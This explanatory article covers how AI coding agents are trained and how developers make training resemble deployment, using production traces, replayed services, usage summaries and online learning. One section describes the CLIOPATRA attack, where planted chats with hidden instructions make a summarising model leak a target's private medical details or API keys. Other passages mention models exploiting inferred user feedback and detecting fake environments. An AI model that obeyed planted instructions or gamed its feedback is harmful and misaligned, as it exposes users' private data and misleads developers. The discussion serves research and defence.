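# Making AI agent training resemble deployment: production traces, replayed services and online learning

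## Why training environments differ from the places agents work

An AI agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and call outside services, using the results to choose its next step. Developers train agents mostly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score and shifts towards behaviour that scored well. Nearly all of these attempts happen in environments that developers built for training. The finished agent then works in places such as a company's codebase or a person's inbox, for people who often give incomplete instructions and change their minds. An agent that did well in training can do noticeably worse there, and developers have several methods for narrowing the difference.

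### One task, from prompt to weight update

The mechanics are easiest to see in coding, because makers of coding tools publish the most detail. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of Composer 2, the model behind the agent in Cursor's code editor, and includes a task from CursorBench, the company's internal test suite. In the task, an engineer says that the second and third attempts at a scoring job succeeded, yet the program still reported failure after three attempts. The engineer asks the agent to check a specific section of code and the production logs. Cursor uses this task for testing, but a training task of the same kind goes through the steps below.

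The environment is everything the agent can act on, here a copy of the codebase on an isolated virtual machine, plus the logs. Between the model and the environment sits the harness, which Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, describe as everything around the model: the system prompt, the tools, the way tool output comes back, and the trimming of a conversation that has grown too long. The harness assembles the prompt and passes it to the model. The model answers with an action, usually a tool call such as a text search, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. In symbols, the model draws action aᵢ from

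π_θ(aᵢ | x, a₁, y₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, the earlier a's are the actions so far, the y's are the responses to them, and θ stands for the model's weights. This rule, which gives a probability to each possible next action, is the policy. Training changes θ and so changes the probabilities.

The bug in Cursor's example is hard to find. The logs contain unrelated warnings, and the fault lies in a build tool, which translated the code so that an error from the first attempt survived into later ones. An agent has to explore to find this. A rollout is one complete attempt by an agent, from the first prompt to the final state of the environment, and it usually produces a set of changed files. A verifier (a test suite, another program or a judging model) then inspects the result and returns a number, the reward. Cursor rewards correct, succinct code that follows good engineering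 practice, and deducts for things like to-do lists that the agent wrote but never finished.

The reward often arrives only at the end of a task, after 10 to more than 100 tool calls according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). To learn from that single number, Cursor runs a group of rollouts on the same prompt and compares their rewards. A policy gradient update then makes actions from rollouts that beat the group's average more probable and actions from the worse ones less probable. A live product seldom allows this comparison. In code completion, each request gets one response and one accept or reject, according to RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*.

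Rollouts are on-policy when they come from the same version of the model that is about to be updated. A long rollout can become off-policy before it finishes, because the weights may change while it runs. Cursor reduces this mismatch by sending new weights to its rollout machines mid-attempt. Logs of last month's customer sessions are even further off-policy because an older model produced them.

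Nothing in this loop refers to deployment. The model gets better at whatever the environment, the harness and the verifier happen to reward.

### Where the match fails

In *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) borrow a definition of the gap from robotics. For a policy π, the gap is G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π), the policy's performance in simulation minus its performance in the real environment, by the same measure. They trace the gap to four elements of the mathematical model behind reinforcement learning: what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how the environment responds, and what earns reward.

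For someone building a training environment, it is more practical to divide this realism gap by what they have to copy: the tasks, the harness, the services and data behind the tools, and the user. These parts don't match those of the other scheme one-to-one. For instance, the harness determines both what the policy sees and what it can do, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) expresses in its equations. Reward is not a separate part in the practical division because the user judges the agent's work in deployment.

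Real requests give much less information than benchmark tasks. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 opening requests from real coding sessions with 1,229 problems from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two standard benchmarks that draw on public GitHub repositories. It found that 88% of the real requests stated the problem and little or nothing else, compared with 7% of the benchmark problems. Kim and colleagues then rewrote 381 benchmark problems to resemble real requests while keeping the code and the correct fix the same, and seven models solved 6.4 percentage points fewer of them on average. Missing information hurt performance, while the casual tone had little effect. The most important missing detail was what the program should have done instead, which was worth about 8 points on bug fixes.

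Open training sets come from much the same place as those tests. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) drew its training tasks from a pool of about 5,000 GitHub issues. Cursor's internal tasks, which come from its own engineers' sessions, change a median of 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two public benchmarks. Many requests don't call for any code change. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to logging, and the most common specific request was to explain existing code. Training on a narrow range of tasks may also make agents worse at others. In early experiments for *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), scores rose in the training domains as reinforcement learning went on, but fell in environments the agents had not seen before.

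Agents can also fail when they are deployed in a different harness from the one they were trained in. Most open training data for coding agents comes from a single harness, OpenHands. Thangarajah and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model that solved 52.6% of SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands but 8.4% in another harness, OpenCode. OpenCode could not parse the format of the model's tool calls, so in most attempts no usable action reached the computer. A second model fell from 49.7% to 20.4% in a minimal harness. Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the drops to fine-tuning, because base models without it vary less between harnesses. But one base model also dropped from 29.0% to 8.0% in the minimal harness, so some of the loss would have happened without fine-tuning.

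Larger models probably suffer much less from a change of harness. Liu and Han ran seven models through three production harnesses. On the hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning with nothing changed. Some pairings of model and harness still work badly. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. The training method also seems to matter. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), models trained to imitate recorded solutions were brittle outside the harness that produced the recordings, while models trained by reinforcement learning adapted. A good match between model and harness also doesn't last, because harness code changes far faster than developers retrain models (*Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, 2026).

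Training environments also differ in the services behind the tools, such as mail, calendars and search. Thousands of rollouts cannot simply run against the real services, because their answers change from day to day, their servers disappear, and their owners limit repeated calls. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had to work around all three problems in *Firefly*. Developers therefore write imitations, which are wrong in small ways. In *ClawsBench*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) built copies of Gmail, Google Calendar, Docs, Drive and Slack, checked them against recordings from real accounts, and found and fixed 11 recurring kinds of error. In one, the copy returned a field with an empty value where the real service omits the field. A script that tests whether the field exists would take one branch in training and the other in deployment.

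*ClawEnvKit* (2026) argues that an imitation with the same addresses, parameters and response structures as the real service exercises the same skills, so the only serious gaps are login procedures and later changes to the service. That assumes the structures match, but several of the errors in *ClawsBench* were in those structures, and were found by comparing them with real responses. Failures are even easier to leave out. The simulated services in *MultiVerse* (2026) have no outages or quota errors by default, so an agent never has to recover from one, whereas *ClawEnvKit* deliberately makes a quarter of calls fail.

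Training often includes no user after the first prompt. In *SWE-chat*, real users corrected the agent, rejected its work, reported a failure or interrupted it in about half of all turns. Users may also edit the same files while the agent is working, which *SWE-Touch* (2026) tests and earlier coding benchmarks do not. Replaying a recorded user's messages cannot replace a live user. As Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *SWE-Together*, the later messages respond to what the first agent did, and a new agent will have done something else.

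The usual substitute for a real user is a user simulator, a second language model that plays the person. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulators with people. They had 451 people play airline and retail customers across 165 tasks, then ran the same agent on the same tasks with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. Simulated customers volunteer names and order numbers early, stay polite, and rarely complain when something goes wrong. The automatic check used as the reward also often disagreed with the human customers, who considered 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successes. These results come from customer service tasks with paid participants playing a role, and the size of the gap in coding could be quite different.

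### The computer is easier to copy than the person

Cursor's post *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) argues for learning from live users. According to the post, coding suits reinforcement learning because a faithful simulation of the working environment is much easier to build than it would be for a robot. But in production Composer also works with the person directing it, who is far harder to simulate than the computer. Models that imitate users introduce errors of their own, which learning from real users avoids, so Cursor also updates Composer from live sessions.

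A developer's computer is easier to reproduce in training than the developer, because a virtual machine can run the same software the developer uses, while a simulated user only approximates a person. Cursor concludes that the gap between training and deployment is widest for simulated users. It has a product to promote, but the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) independently reaches the same conclusion. Copying the computer still takes effort. Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the copy must be as close as possible, partly because a model can sometimes detect that it is running in a fake environment.

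Training with real users avoids the errors of simulating their behaviour, but real users rarely give a score. The developer has to infer a score from what users do next, and that inference can also be wrong. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model can learn to exploit this inference.

### What real data has to improve on

Simulated training has worked very well for coding, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, while Kimi K2.5, the open model Cursor started from, scored 36.0%. That gain reflects both reinforcement learning and further pretraining on code, and Cursor wrote the test. The gap was smaller on the public SWE-bench Multilingual, where Composer 2 scored 73.7% and Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% in Cursor's harness and 73.0% in its maker's own results. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the successor, Composer 2.5, came close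 to the leading coding agents of mid-2026 at $0.44 per task, compared with $4.14 for one of its strongest rivals.

Some skills seem to need little realism in training. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained search agents in fictional worlds generated by a set of rules, with no human or language model involved, and the agents then performed well at real search.

Simulation is therefore the baseline for judging what real data adds. That contribution is likely to differ across the parts of the gap between training and deployment, because each method addresses only some of them and needs different data.

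| Method | Part of the gap | Real data it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising usage in aggregate | Tasks | Many users' conversations, boiled down to topics and counts | Summaries too coarse to build a working task from |
| Reading production traces, the records of real sessions | Tasks, user | Messages, tool calls, edits, and whether the code was still there later | Mistaking code that nobody checked for code that was good |
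| Rebuilding sessions as tasks with a simulated user | Tasks, user | The full session and the exact version of the code | Few sessions survive (109 of 11,260 for Wu and colleagues), and the simulator may misplay the user |
| Training inside the production harness | Harness | No user data, only the product's own software | The harness changes after training |
| Record-and-replay: storing a service's real responses and serving them again | Services and data | Recorded requests and responses | The agent makes a request that nobody recorded |
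| Digital twins (working imitations of a system) and staging clones (separate copies of a company's software and data) | Services and data | Observed behaviour of the service, or the company's own records | Small errors in the imitation; exposure of confidential data in the copy |
| Online learning from code completions | All four, for very short tasks | Each accepted or rejected suggestion | A click says little about whether the code was right |
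| Online learning from live agent sessions | All four | Users' follow-up messages and the fate of the agent's edits | The model learns to exploit the feedback |
| Reinforcement fine-tuning for one customer | Tasks, and that customer's idea of success | The customer's examples and a way to grade them | High scores from a flaw in the grader |

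## Summarising usage in aggregate to choose training tasks

To match training tasks to real use, a developer needs to know what people use the product for. Users' conversations contain private and commercial information, and there are far too many for staff to read. Several AI companies therefore use language models to read the conversations, and staff see only topics and counts. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented of these systems, which Anthropic built for conversations with Claude.

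### From a conversation to a cluster

One user in WildChat, a public collection of a million chats, asked how to reduce GPU use while fine-tuning a language model. In Clio, a small Claude model first summarises such a request in a sentence, under instructions to leave out names, places and other identifying details. A second model turns the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into k groups, each around a central point, where k can be in the thousands.

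Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or separate accounts. Willison (2024) reports in the blog post *Clio* that the goal was at least 1,000 users per cluster. A larger model then reads a sample of the cluster's summaries, along with some from other clusters for contrast, and writes a title and a short description. An auditing model grades the description for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio drops the cluster if the grade is below 3.

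Clio put the GPU request in a cluster about technical guidance on developing language models. It arranges clusters in a hierarchy, and at the top level the same request falls under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". Only the lowest level is much use for choosing training tasks. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that the whole process costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

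In a test on 19,476 artificial chats covering 20 known topics, Clio put 94% under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. The topic names were given in advance, so this mostly tested how well Clio sorts chats, and much less whether it can discover topics by itself. Reviewers also checked 200 summaries of real conversations and found 96% accurate. The errors came mainly from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left some requests out. Sessions with coding agents are often long, so Clio may do worse on them.

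The auditing model found private information in about 10% of 5,000 raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. The test's weakness is that an auditing model was both one of the safeguards and the means of checking whether they worked. In a separate check, the auditing model was 98% accurate on 1,237 deliberately difficult examples, about half of which were made by adding invented private details to clean cluster descriptions.

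### Coding agents and shifting use

By 2025 Anthropic had run Clio on more than four million conversations to see which economic tasks people use Claude for. In 2026 Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside groups design their own studies. One of them, the AI evaluation organisation METR, is studying about 250,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. METR's early results suggest that newer models save users more time.

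Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. *Seven Months In* (2026) reports that debugging fell from 33% of sessions to 19% over that period. Operations work, such as deploying and running software, rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis from about 10% to 20%. A training set that matched usage at the start would have heavily overrepresented debugging by the end.

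The choice of users also matters. METR's sample came from individual subscribers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models, and excluded business and API customers. Training tasks chosen from such a sample could miss a lot of professional work.

### Differential privacy

Clio's safeguards are empirical: they work as long as the models reliably remove private details and notice the ones that remain. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the published result. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, apply it to summaries of chatbot use. In their definition, a randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible outputs E,

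Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, including a particular conversation can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. A small positive δ lets the outcome's probability exceed that limit by at most δ.

The usual method for a count is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution. One conversation changes the size of a cluster by at most 1, so the noise needs a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.4 when ε is 1. This barely affects the counts for common uses but makes those for rare uses imprecise, since 1.4 is 0.14% of a cluster of 1,000 conversations and 28% of a cluster of 5.

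This protects single conversations, but one person may have many conversations with a coding agent. To protect someone with up to 50, the noise has to be 50 times larger, with a standard deviation of about 71, or 7% of a cluster of 1,000. Urania protects only single conversations, and Liu and colleagues leave protecting whole users as an open problem.

Urania begins like Clio, with summaries and embeddings, but uses a differentially private form of k-means. It adds noise to the cluster sizes and skips clusters that fall below a threshold. For each conversation in a sample from the cluster, a model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts too, and keeps the most frequent keywords. Another model then writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone.

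Urania's privacy protections make its summaries less detailed. Liu and colleagues compared it with a simplified version of Clio and found that it recovered 72% of the same topics at their loosest privacy setting and 8% at the strictest, as the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. They attribute this mainly to the private clustering. In one example, a user asked how to extract the last character of a file in Bash, a command-line language, and convert it to hexadecimal. The Clio-like system filed this under scripting and command-line automation, which could give a developer an idea for a training task. Urania filed it under "Software Development, Version Control, and Educational Resources", which is too broad to help much.

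Google has nevertheless used Urania on real requests to its image generator, Nano Banana, as *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) reports. According to *SHIP* (2026), which presents a newer method, privacy-preserving methods also tend to publish each attribute separately. A developer might then learn how many sessions involve debugging and how many involve Python, but not how many involve debugging Python.

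### An attack on Clio, and the replies

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, showed that an attacker who plants conversations can extract private information from a Clio-like system. They built a local copy of Clio, left out the audit to test it separately, and fed the copy 1,000 WildChat chats plus an invented medical chat as the target. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease.

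The attacker writes a chat with the same known details, so it will probably join the target's cluster, and submits one fewer copy than the minimum cluster size. The cluster is then kept only if the target's chat is in it. Instructions hidden in the planted chats tell the summarising model to include the disease in its description.

With Claude models in the pipeline, the attack found the right disease for 39% of targets, compared with 22% for guessing from the known details. An attacker who answered only when the planted chats had worked gave an answer for 17% of targets and was right about all of them. The auditing model passed all 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted a disease, and gave more than half of them the best possible grade.

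The attack gets much harder as the dataset grows. With 100,000 chats, it worked on 2% of targets, even when the attacker knew five symptoms. In a coding test, Annamalai and colleagues recovered API keys, the secret codes that give a program access to a service, from 56 of 100 chats. But those chats included an instruction for the assistant to reproduce the key exactly, which probably made the keys easier to extract.

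Against Urania at ε = 25, only 48% of the attacker's confident answers were right with the Claude models, compared with 100% against Clio. Differential privacy guarantees almost nothing at that setting, since e²⁵ is about 72 billion, so the result is evidence that the noise helps in practice but doesn't prove that Urania is safe.

Anthropic acknowledged the risk when Annamalai and colleagues reported it, but doubts that the attack is practical. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) points out that outsiders learn a study's dates only afterwards, and that the planted chats would have to survive random sampling from a huge amount of traffic, then automated and human review. Researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the clusters that Anthropic was about to publish, and failed. However, they linked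 one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description had kept some of the project's wording. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not consider planted chats, and that outside researchers or people they know could learn a study's design in advance. The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines writes in *Research highlight* that Clio may not need differential privacy in practice, partly because Anthropic was not publishing the data, but that Anthropic should have explained why it thought weaker protection was enough. Anthropic has since published the cluster descriptions from its work with outside researchers.

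A developer choosing training tasks can keep the summaries inside the company, where an outside attacker would not see them, but fake traffic could still distort the counts. Clio once found a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords that came from a network of automated accounts. A developer who chose tasks from that cluster without checking the source would have based them on spammers' requests.

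### From usage shares to a task mixture

Usage shares alone are a poor guide to what to build, because the model may already do the most common tasks well. A simple correction is to multiply each task type's share of sessions, uᵢ, by its failure rate, fᵢ, and divide a planned total of N environments in proportion. Subtracting the nᵢ environments that already exist gives the number to build:

newᵢ = N · uᵢfᵢ / Σⱼuⱼfⱼ − nᵢ

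Suppose a developer has 600 environments and wants 2,000. The usage shares below roughly follow the recent Claude Code figures, but the failure rates and environment counts are invented.

| Task type | Share of sessions | Failure rate | Failures per 100 sessions | Existing environments | To build, by usage alone | To build, by usage × failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 20% | 20% | 4 | 300 | 100 | 20 |
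| Operations | 20% | 40% | 8 | 40 | 360 | 600 |
| Writing and data analysis | 20% | 15% | 3 | 60 | 340 | 180 |
| New features and other work | 40% | 25% | 10 | 200 | 600 | 600 |

Operations accounts for 32% of failures, so it should have 640 of the 2,000 environments. It already has 40, so it needs 600 more. Debugging needs only 20 new environments, but the same formula would give 240 with the usage shares from seven months earlier (33% debugging, 14% operations, 10% writing and data analysis).

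The failure rates are the hardest numbers to obtain because nobody reads the sessions, so a model has to judge which ones failed. Anthropic warns that a model asked to name a problem in every conversation will find one, however small, and recommends giving it a "nothing notable" option. The wording of the question also matters, as some of the outside researchers' questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. Such errors are hard to catch when nobody can check the conversations.

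A high failure rate doesn't always justify building more environments. Some sessions fail because the user left out something essential. And if the model fails every attempt at a task, no attempt scores above the group's average, so the task provides no signal for reinforcement learning.

The shares are more reliable with a fixed list of task types than with clusters, because two runs of Clio on the same data produce different clusters. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and OpenAI's system for studying ChatGPT use already uses predefined labels. Fixed categories would also allow differential privacy with little loss of accuracy, because they avoid the private clustering that made Urania lose so much detail. If each session belongs to one category, noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 sessions per category is enough for ε = 1. However, a fixed list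 cannot reveal a kind of work that nobody thought to include.

### What developers have done with the summaries

Anthropic has described using such summaries to choose training data for chat, though not for agents. In a 2024 interview that Willison quotes, its staff said they look for clusters where Claude often refuses harmless requests. They then generate synthetic examples on those topics and hire people to write others. They leave the users' own conversations out of the training data so that the model cannot memorise them.

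In 2026 Anthropic studied the personal guidance that people sought in a sample of about 639,000 conversations, and used the findings to create training data on relationship advice for Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was half as likely as Opus 4.6 to be sycophantic (too ready to agree with the user) when giving relationship advice, though other changes between the two models may have contributed.

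Using usage summaries to set the mix of agent environments seems to be mostly a proposal so far. *What LLM Users Want*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, suggests tailoring training and testing data to observed use, and a company could balance an internal test suite like CursorBench in the same way. But even a precise cluster title such as "fix failing deployment scripts" doesn't include a codebase, logs or a way to check a solution, so the developer has to write those or take them from recorded sessions.

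## Reading success and failure from recorded coding sessions

A production trace, the record of a session, contains the user's messages, the agent's replies, each tool call with its result, and the edits to files. The requests and code are real, and the user's reactions give clues to whether the agent did well. Some traces include commits (saved versions of the code), which show how much of the agent's work the user kept. Traces can also contain passwords and access keys.

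The period a trace covers depends on who records it. The maker of a code editor can look at the same file again weeks later, but a chat log ends with the last message.

### Events that can serve as feedback

| Event | What it measures | When it arrives | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit rating | The user's overall impression | Right after the answer, if at all | Few users give one, and they may not have found the bugs yet |
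| Correction | A specific difference between the result and what the user wants | With the next message | The user may have changed the request |
| Dissatisfied follow-up, such as a pasted error message | Whether the result failed or annoyed the user | With the next message, or when the user runs the code | The fault may lie elsewhere, and many users repair things silently |
| Interruption | Whether the user wanted the agent to stop | While the agent works | The user may already have what they need |
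| Revert | Whether the user rejected a change | Minutes to weeks later | Good work also goes when plans change |
| Commit or merge | Whether the code entered the project | Minutes to days later | It may include the user's own repairs, or code nobody read |
| Edit persistence | How much of the agent's code is still there after a set time | Hours to weeks later | Bad code stays if nobody reads it |

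In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge sessions with the coding agent OpenHands and found problems with two obvious labels, ratings and merges. Ratings can reflect surface impressions or accidental clicks. A merged pull request, a proposed set of changes that a project accepts, may combine several sessions with fixes the user made by hand.

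Follow-up messages are more common. Heule and Katz explain in *Continually improving our agent harness* that Cursor uses a language model to read what users write after the agent's first output. They treat moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success and pasting an error trace as a reliable sign of failure. Jackson and colleagues report that feedback currently arrives within an hour of a suggested edit. They expect it to become rarer but clearer as tasks get longer, because users will judge finished work.

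Interruptions are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sorted 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by their apparent reason. In 32% the user supplied missing context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow or doing too much. But in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step themselves. Experienced users interrupt in about 9% of turns and new users in 5%, probably because experienced users let the agent run without approving each action, then step in when necessary. Counting every interruption as a failure would therefore make the agent appear to perform worse for experienced users.

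Acceptance also depends on the user. Cursor found that developers accept the agent's edits about 6% more often for each additional standard deviation of experience. The same edit could therefore get different labels from different users.

A session's success is hardest to judge when the user says nothing and never returns. They may have abandoned a useless answer, or copied a good one and closed the window.

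### Whether the code stays

Edit persistence measures how much of the agent's code users keep, so it doesn't require them to say anything. Cursor's version, the Keep Rate, is the fraction of the agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. A low rate suggests that users had to rewrite the code or ask the agent to fix it.

The code editor Windsurf used a similar measure in May 2025. Cognition's *SWE-1* (2025) describes "Daily Lines Contributed per User", the average number of lines that the editor's agent wrote and the user accepted and kept over a fixed time. In a blind experiment, each user had the same model throughout, so the measure also reflected whether people came back. However, a model can raise its total by writing longer code. Windsurf also tracked the agent's share of all changes in the files it had edited, and this share depends less on how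 often people use the agent.

Wang and colleagues calculate persistence for each segment, meaning one user request and the work that follows until the agent declares itself finished:

survival = (the segment's lines in the final merged change) / (all lines the segment added or modified)

This requires tracing commits back to the request that produced them. Wang and colleagues could do so for only 4% of about 152,000 segments. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter coding model on 3,673 of these segments whose code had survived in full, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 46.6% to 50.4%. Fine-tuning on the same number of randomly chosen segments gave 46.2%. The 3.8-point gain is only 19 problems out of 500, so some of it could be chance.

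### SWE-chat

Companies rarely publish their traces, so most public evidence comes from volunteers. For SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues searched GitHub for public repositories whose developers had turned on Entire.io, an open-source tool that records agent sessions and links them to commits. They then replayed the agent's edits to work out which of its lines ended up in the commit.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first release, in April 2026, had about 6,000 sessions and that users pushed back in 41% of turns. By September the collection had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users and 707 repositories, with 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls.

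A small language model labels pushback by reading the conversation up to each user message and assigning the message to one of four categories. A correction redirects the agent or supplies missing information, a rejection refuses or undoes its work, and a failure report describes something broken. Everything else counts as no pushback. Interruptions don't need to be labeled by the model because the log records them.

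In the September data, users pushed back in about 46% of Claude Code turns, and interruptions brought the total to 50%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. By contrast, Anthropic found in its own, much larger data that Claude Code asked questions more often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues call their 3% figure surprising but don't explain it.

The pushback figure is imprecise. On 100 messages that two people had labelled, the model chose the right category for 67% and correctly judged whether there was any pushback in 79%. If the errors in detecting pushback were all false positives, the true rate could be as low as 25%, and if they were all missed pushback, it could be as high as 67%.

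Stricter definitions also give much lower failure rates. Tang and colleagues combined the April release with almost 15,000 other sessions and looked for episodes in which the user visibly objected to the agent's actions. A second check rejected 46% of the candidates, often because the supposed failure depended on actions outside the log. In command-line sessions, most of which came from SWE-chat, they found about 5 episodes per 100 user turns. Part of the difference arises because one episode can include several complaints. The finding that users push back in nearly every other turn fairly describes how often people redirect agents, but it is a poor estimate of how often agents fail.

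SWE-chat also shows that the share of code users keep can be a misleading measure of success. Overall, 59% of the lines agents wrote reached a commit, up from 44% in the April release. The share was 65% in sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the committed code, and 56% where the user wrote some of it too. Yet an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in commits written almost entirely by agents, compared with 0.15 in those written by both. Baumann and colleagues suggest that users may have kept more of the less secure code because they checked it less.

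The dataset is missing some of the worst sessions, because it includes only sessions that led to a commit and a user who abandons all of the agent's output commits nothing. Baumann and colleagues had a model rate the success of each recorded session from 0 to 100, and the average was 73. If abandoned sessions made up 20% of the full total and each scored zero, the average would fall to 59.

SWE-chat's users are also unusual because they are early adopters who work on public code and agreed to publish their sessions. About 16% of sessions come from Entire.io's own repository, and 69% come from Claude Code. By comparison, Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions covered about 235,000 people. SWE-chat has no sessions from companies with private codebases, where agents may struggle more with old, undocumented code or less with tidy internal libraries.

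### A correction or a changed request

SWE-chat's "correction" label includes messages in which the user changes the requirements. One example in the classifier's instructions is a user who later decides to skip the tests. The agent did nothing wrong, so a reward that counted the message as a failure would penalize the model for following the user's earlier instructions.

Wang and colleagues distinguish corrections from direction changes. A user's message is a correction if the goal is unchanged but the agent got a detail wrong. It is a direction change if the user adds a goal or constraint, or asks a question that redirects the work. A language model applies these rules without access to what later happened to the code.

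Direction changes had no clear effect on whether the work succeeded, which supports counting them separately from errors. Corrections lowered the success rate by about 3 percentage points, which could be chance, and requests to remove or revert work lowered it by 13. That last result is partly circular, since code that a user asks the agent to delete is unlikely to survive. Expressions of frustration had no clear effect, perhaps because annoyed users persist until the code works.

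It is unclear how often users change their requests. Wang and colleagues found almost three times as many direction changes as corrections among segments with known outcomes, although some of the direction changes were questions. Anthropic attributed only 5% of interruptions to changed requirements. In SWE-chat, users changed their overall goal in at most 8% of sessions. People probably adjust the details often and the goal seldom, but no source measures both in the same sessions.

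Unclear requests also create a middle case that no rule settles. In one session from Tang and colleagues, a user asked whether the agent could paginate a list. The agent built a page that loads more items as the user scrolls, and the user then asked how to get to the next page. The user may have wanted page buttons all along, or may have realised this only after seeing the result. Tang and colleagues trace 15% of episodes to unclear instructions like this one. Asking first would often be better, but we can't confirm from the log that it would have helped.

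### One session, labelled

In this invented session, a user wants to export invoices from a billing page. The agent commits its work after each request.

| Time | What happens | Label under SWE-chat's scheme | Was the agent's earlier work at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The user asks for a CSV file with the year first in each date. The agent writes 80 lines but puts the day first. | No pushback | There is no earlier work |
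| 10:06 | The user repeats the date format. The agent replaces 5 lines. | Correction | Yes, it ignored an instruction |
| 10:10 | The user reports that the accountants want an Excel file instead. The agent replaces 45 of the original lines with 60 new ones. | Correction | No, the request changed |
| 10:25 | The user pastes an error about a missing library. The agent adds 5 lines. | Failure report | Probably, unless the user's computer was set up wrongly |
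| 10:31 | The agent starts writing documentation. The user stops it and merges the code. | Interruption | Unclear |
| Two weeks later | All the merged code is still there. It leaves out refunded invoices, and nobody has noticed. | None | Yes |

Three of the four messages count as pushback, but one of those three followed no error. The survival score also penalizes the agent for changes that weren't its fault. Of the first 80 lines, 30 reached the merged version, so the first segment scores 37.5%. Only 5 lines disappeared because of the agent's mistake. The other 45 were lost because the request changed, and if they had survived, the score would be 94%. The most serious fault, the missing refunds, gets no negative label.

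For training, the 10:10 message should count as a new request and carry no penalty for the work before it. The 10:06 message is a negative label, but only for the date formatting. The interruption is best left unlabelled.

### What a better action would have achieved

The log contains only the result of what the agent did, so we can't tell from it whether a different action would have worked better. If the agent had asked at 10:00 which file format the accountants needed, it might have avoided 45 lines of wasted work. But the user might have answered "CSV", because the accountants hadn't yet said otherwise.

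A recorded session contains one attempt at a task, so reinforcement learning has no second attempt to compare it with. Even when the outcome is good, the recording doesn't show whether another approach would have been faster or safer. The cause of a failure is also often unclear from the log. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause of 27% of their episodes, and 91% had no visible resolution, though users may have fixed the code themselves outside the recording.

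A follow-up message does sometimes reveal what the user wanted. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses this by giving the model the same conversation again together with the user's follow-up. For each token (a word or part of a word) yᵢ in the original answer, it calculates

log π_θ(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) − log π_θ(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)

where x is the conversation before the answer, o is the follow-up and y₍<ᵢ₎ is the answer up to that point. The result is negative where the model, knowing the complaint, would have been less likely to write that token. If a user complains that they asked for only "yes" or "no", a long explanation should score badly.

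That works best when the complaint nearly determines the right answer. In the invoice session, the 10:06 message is enough to fix the date format, but the 10:25 error could have several fixes, and each would have to be run to see whether it works. That requires restoring the codebase to its state at 10:25 and letting the agent try again. Wu and colleagues did this with SWE-chat sessions to build SWE-Together.

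## Rebuilding recorded sessions as training tasks with simulated users

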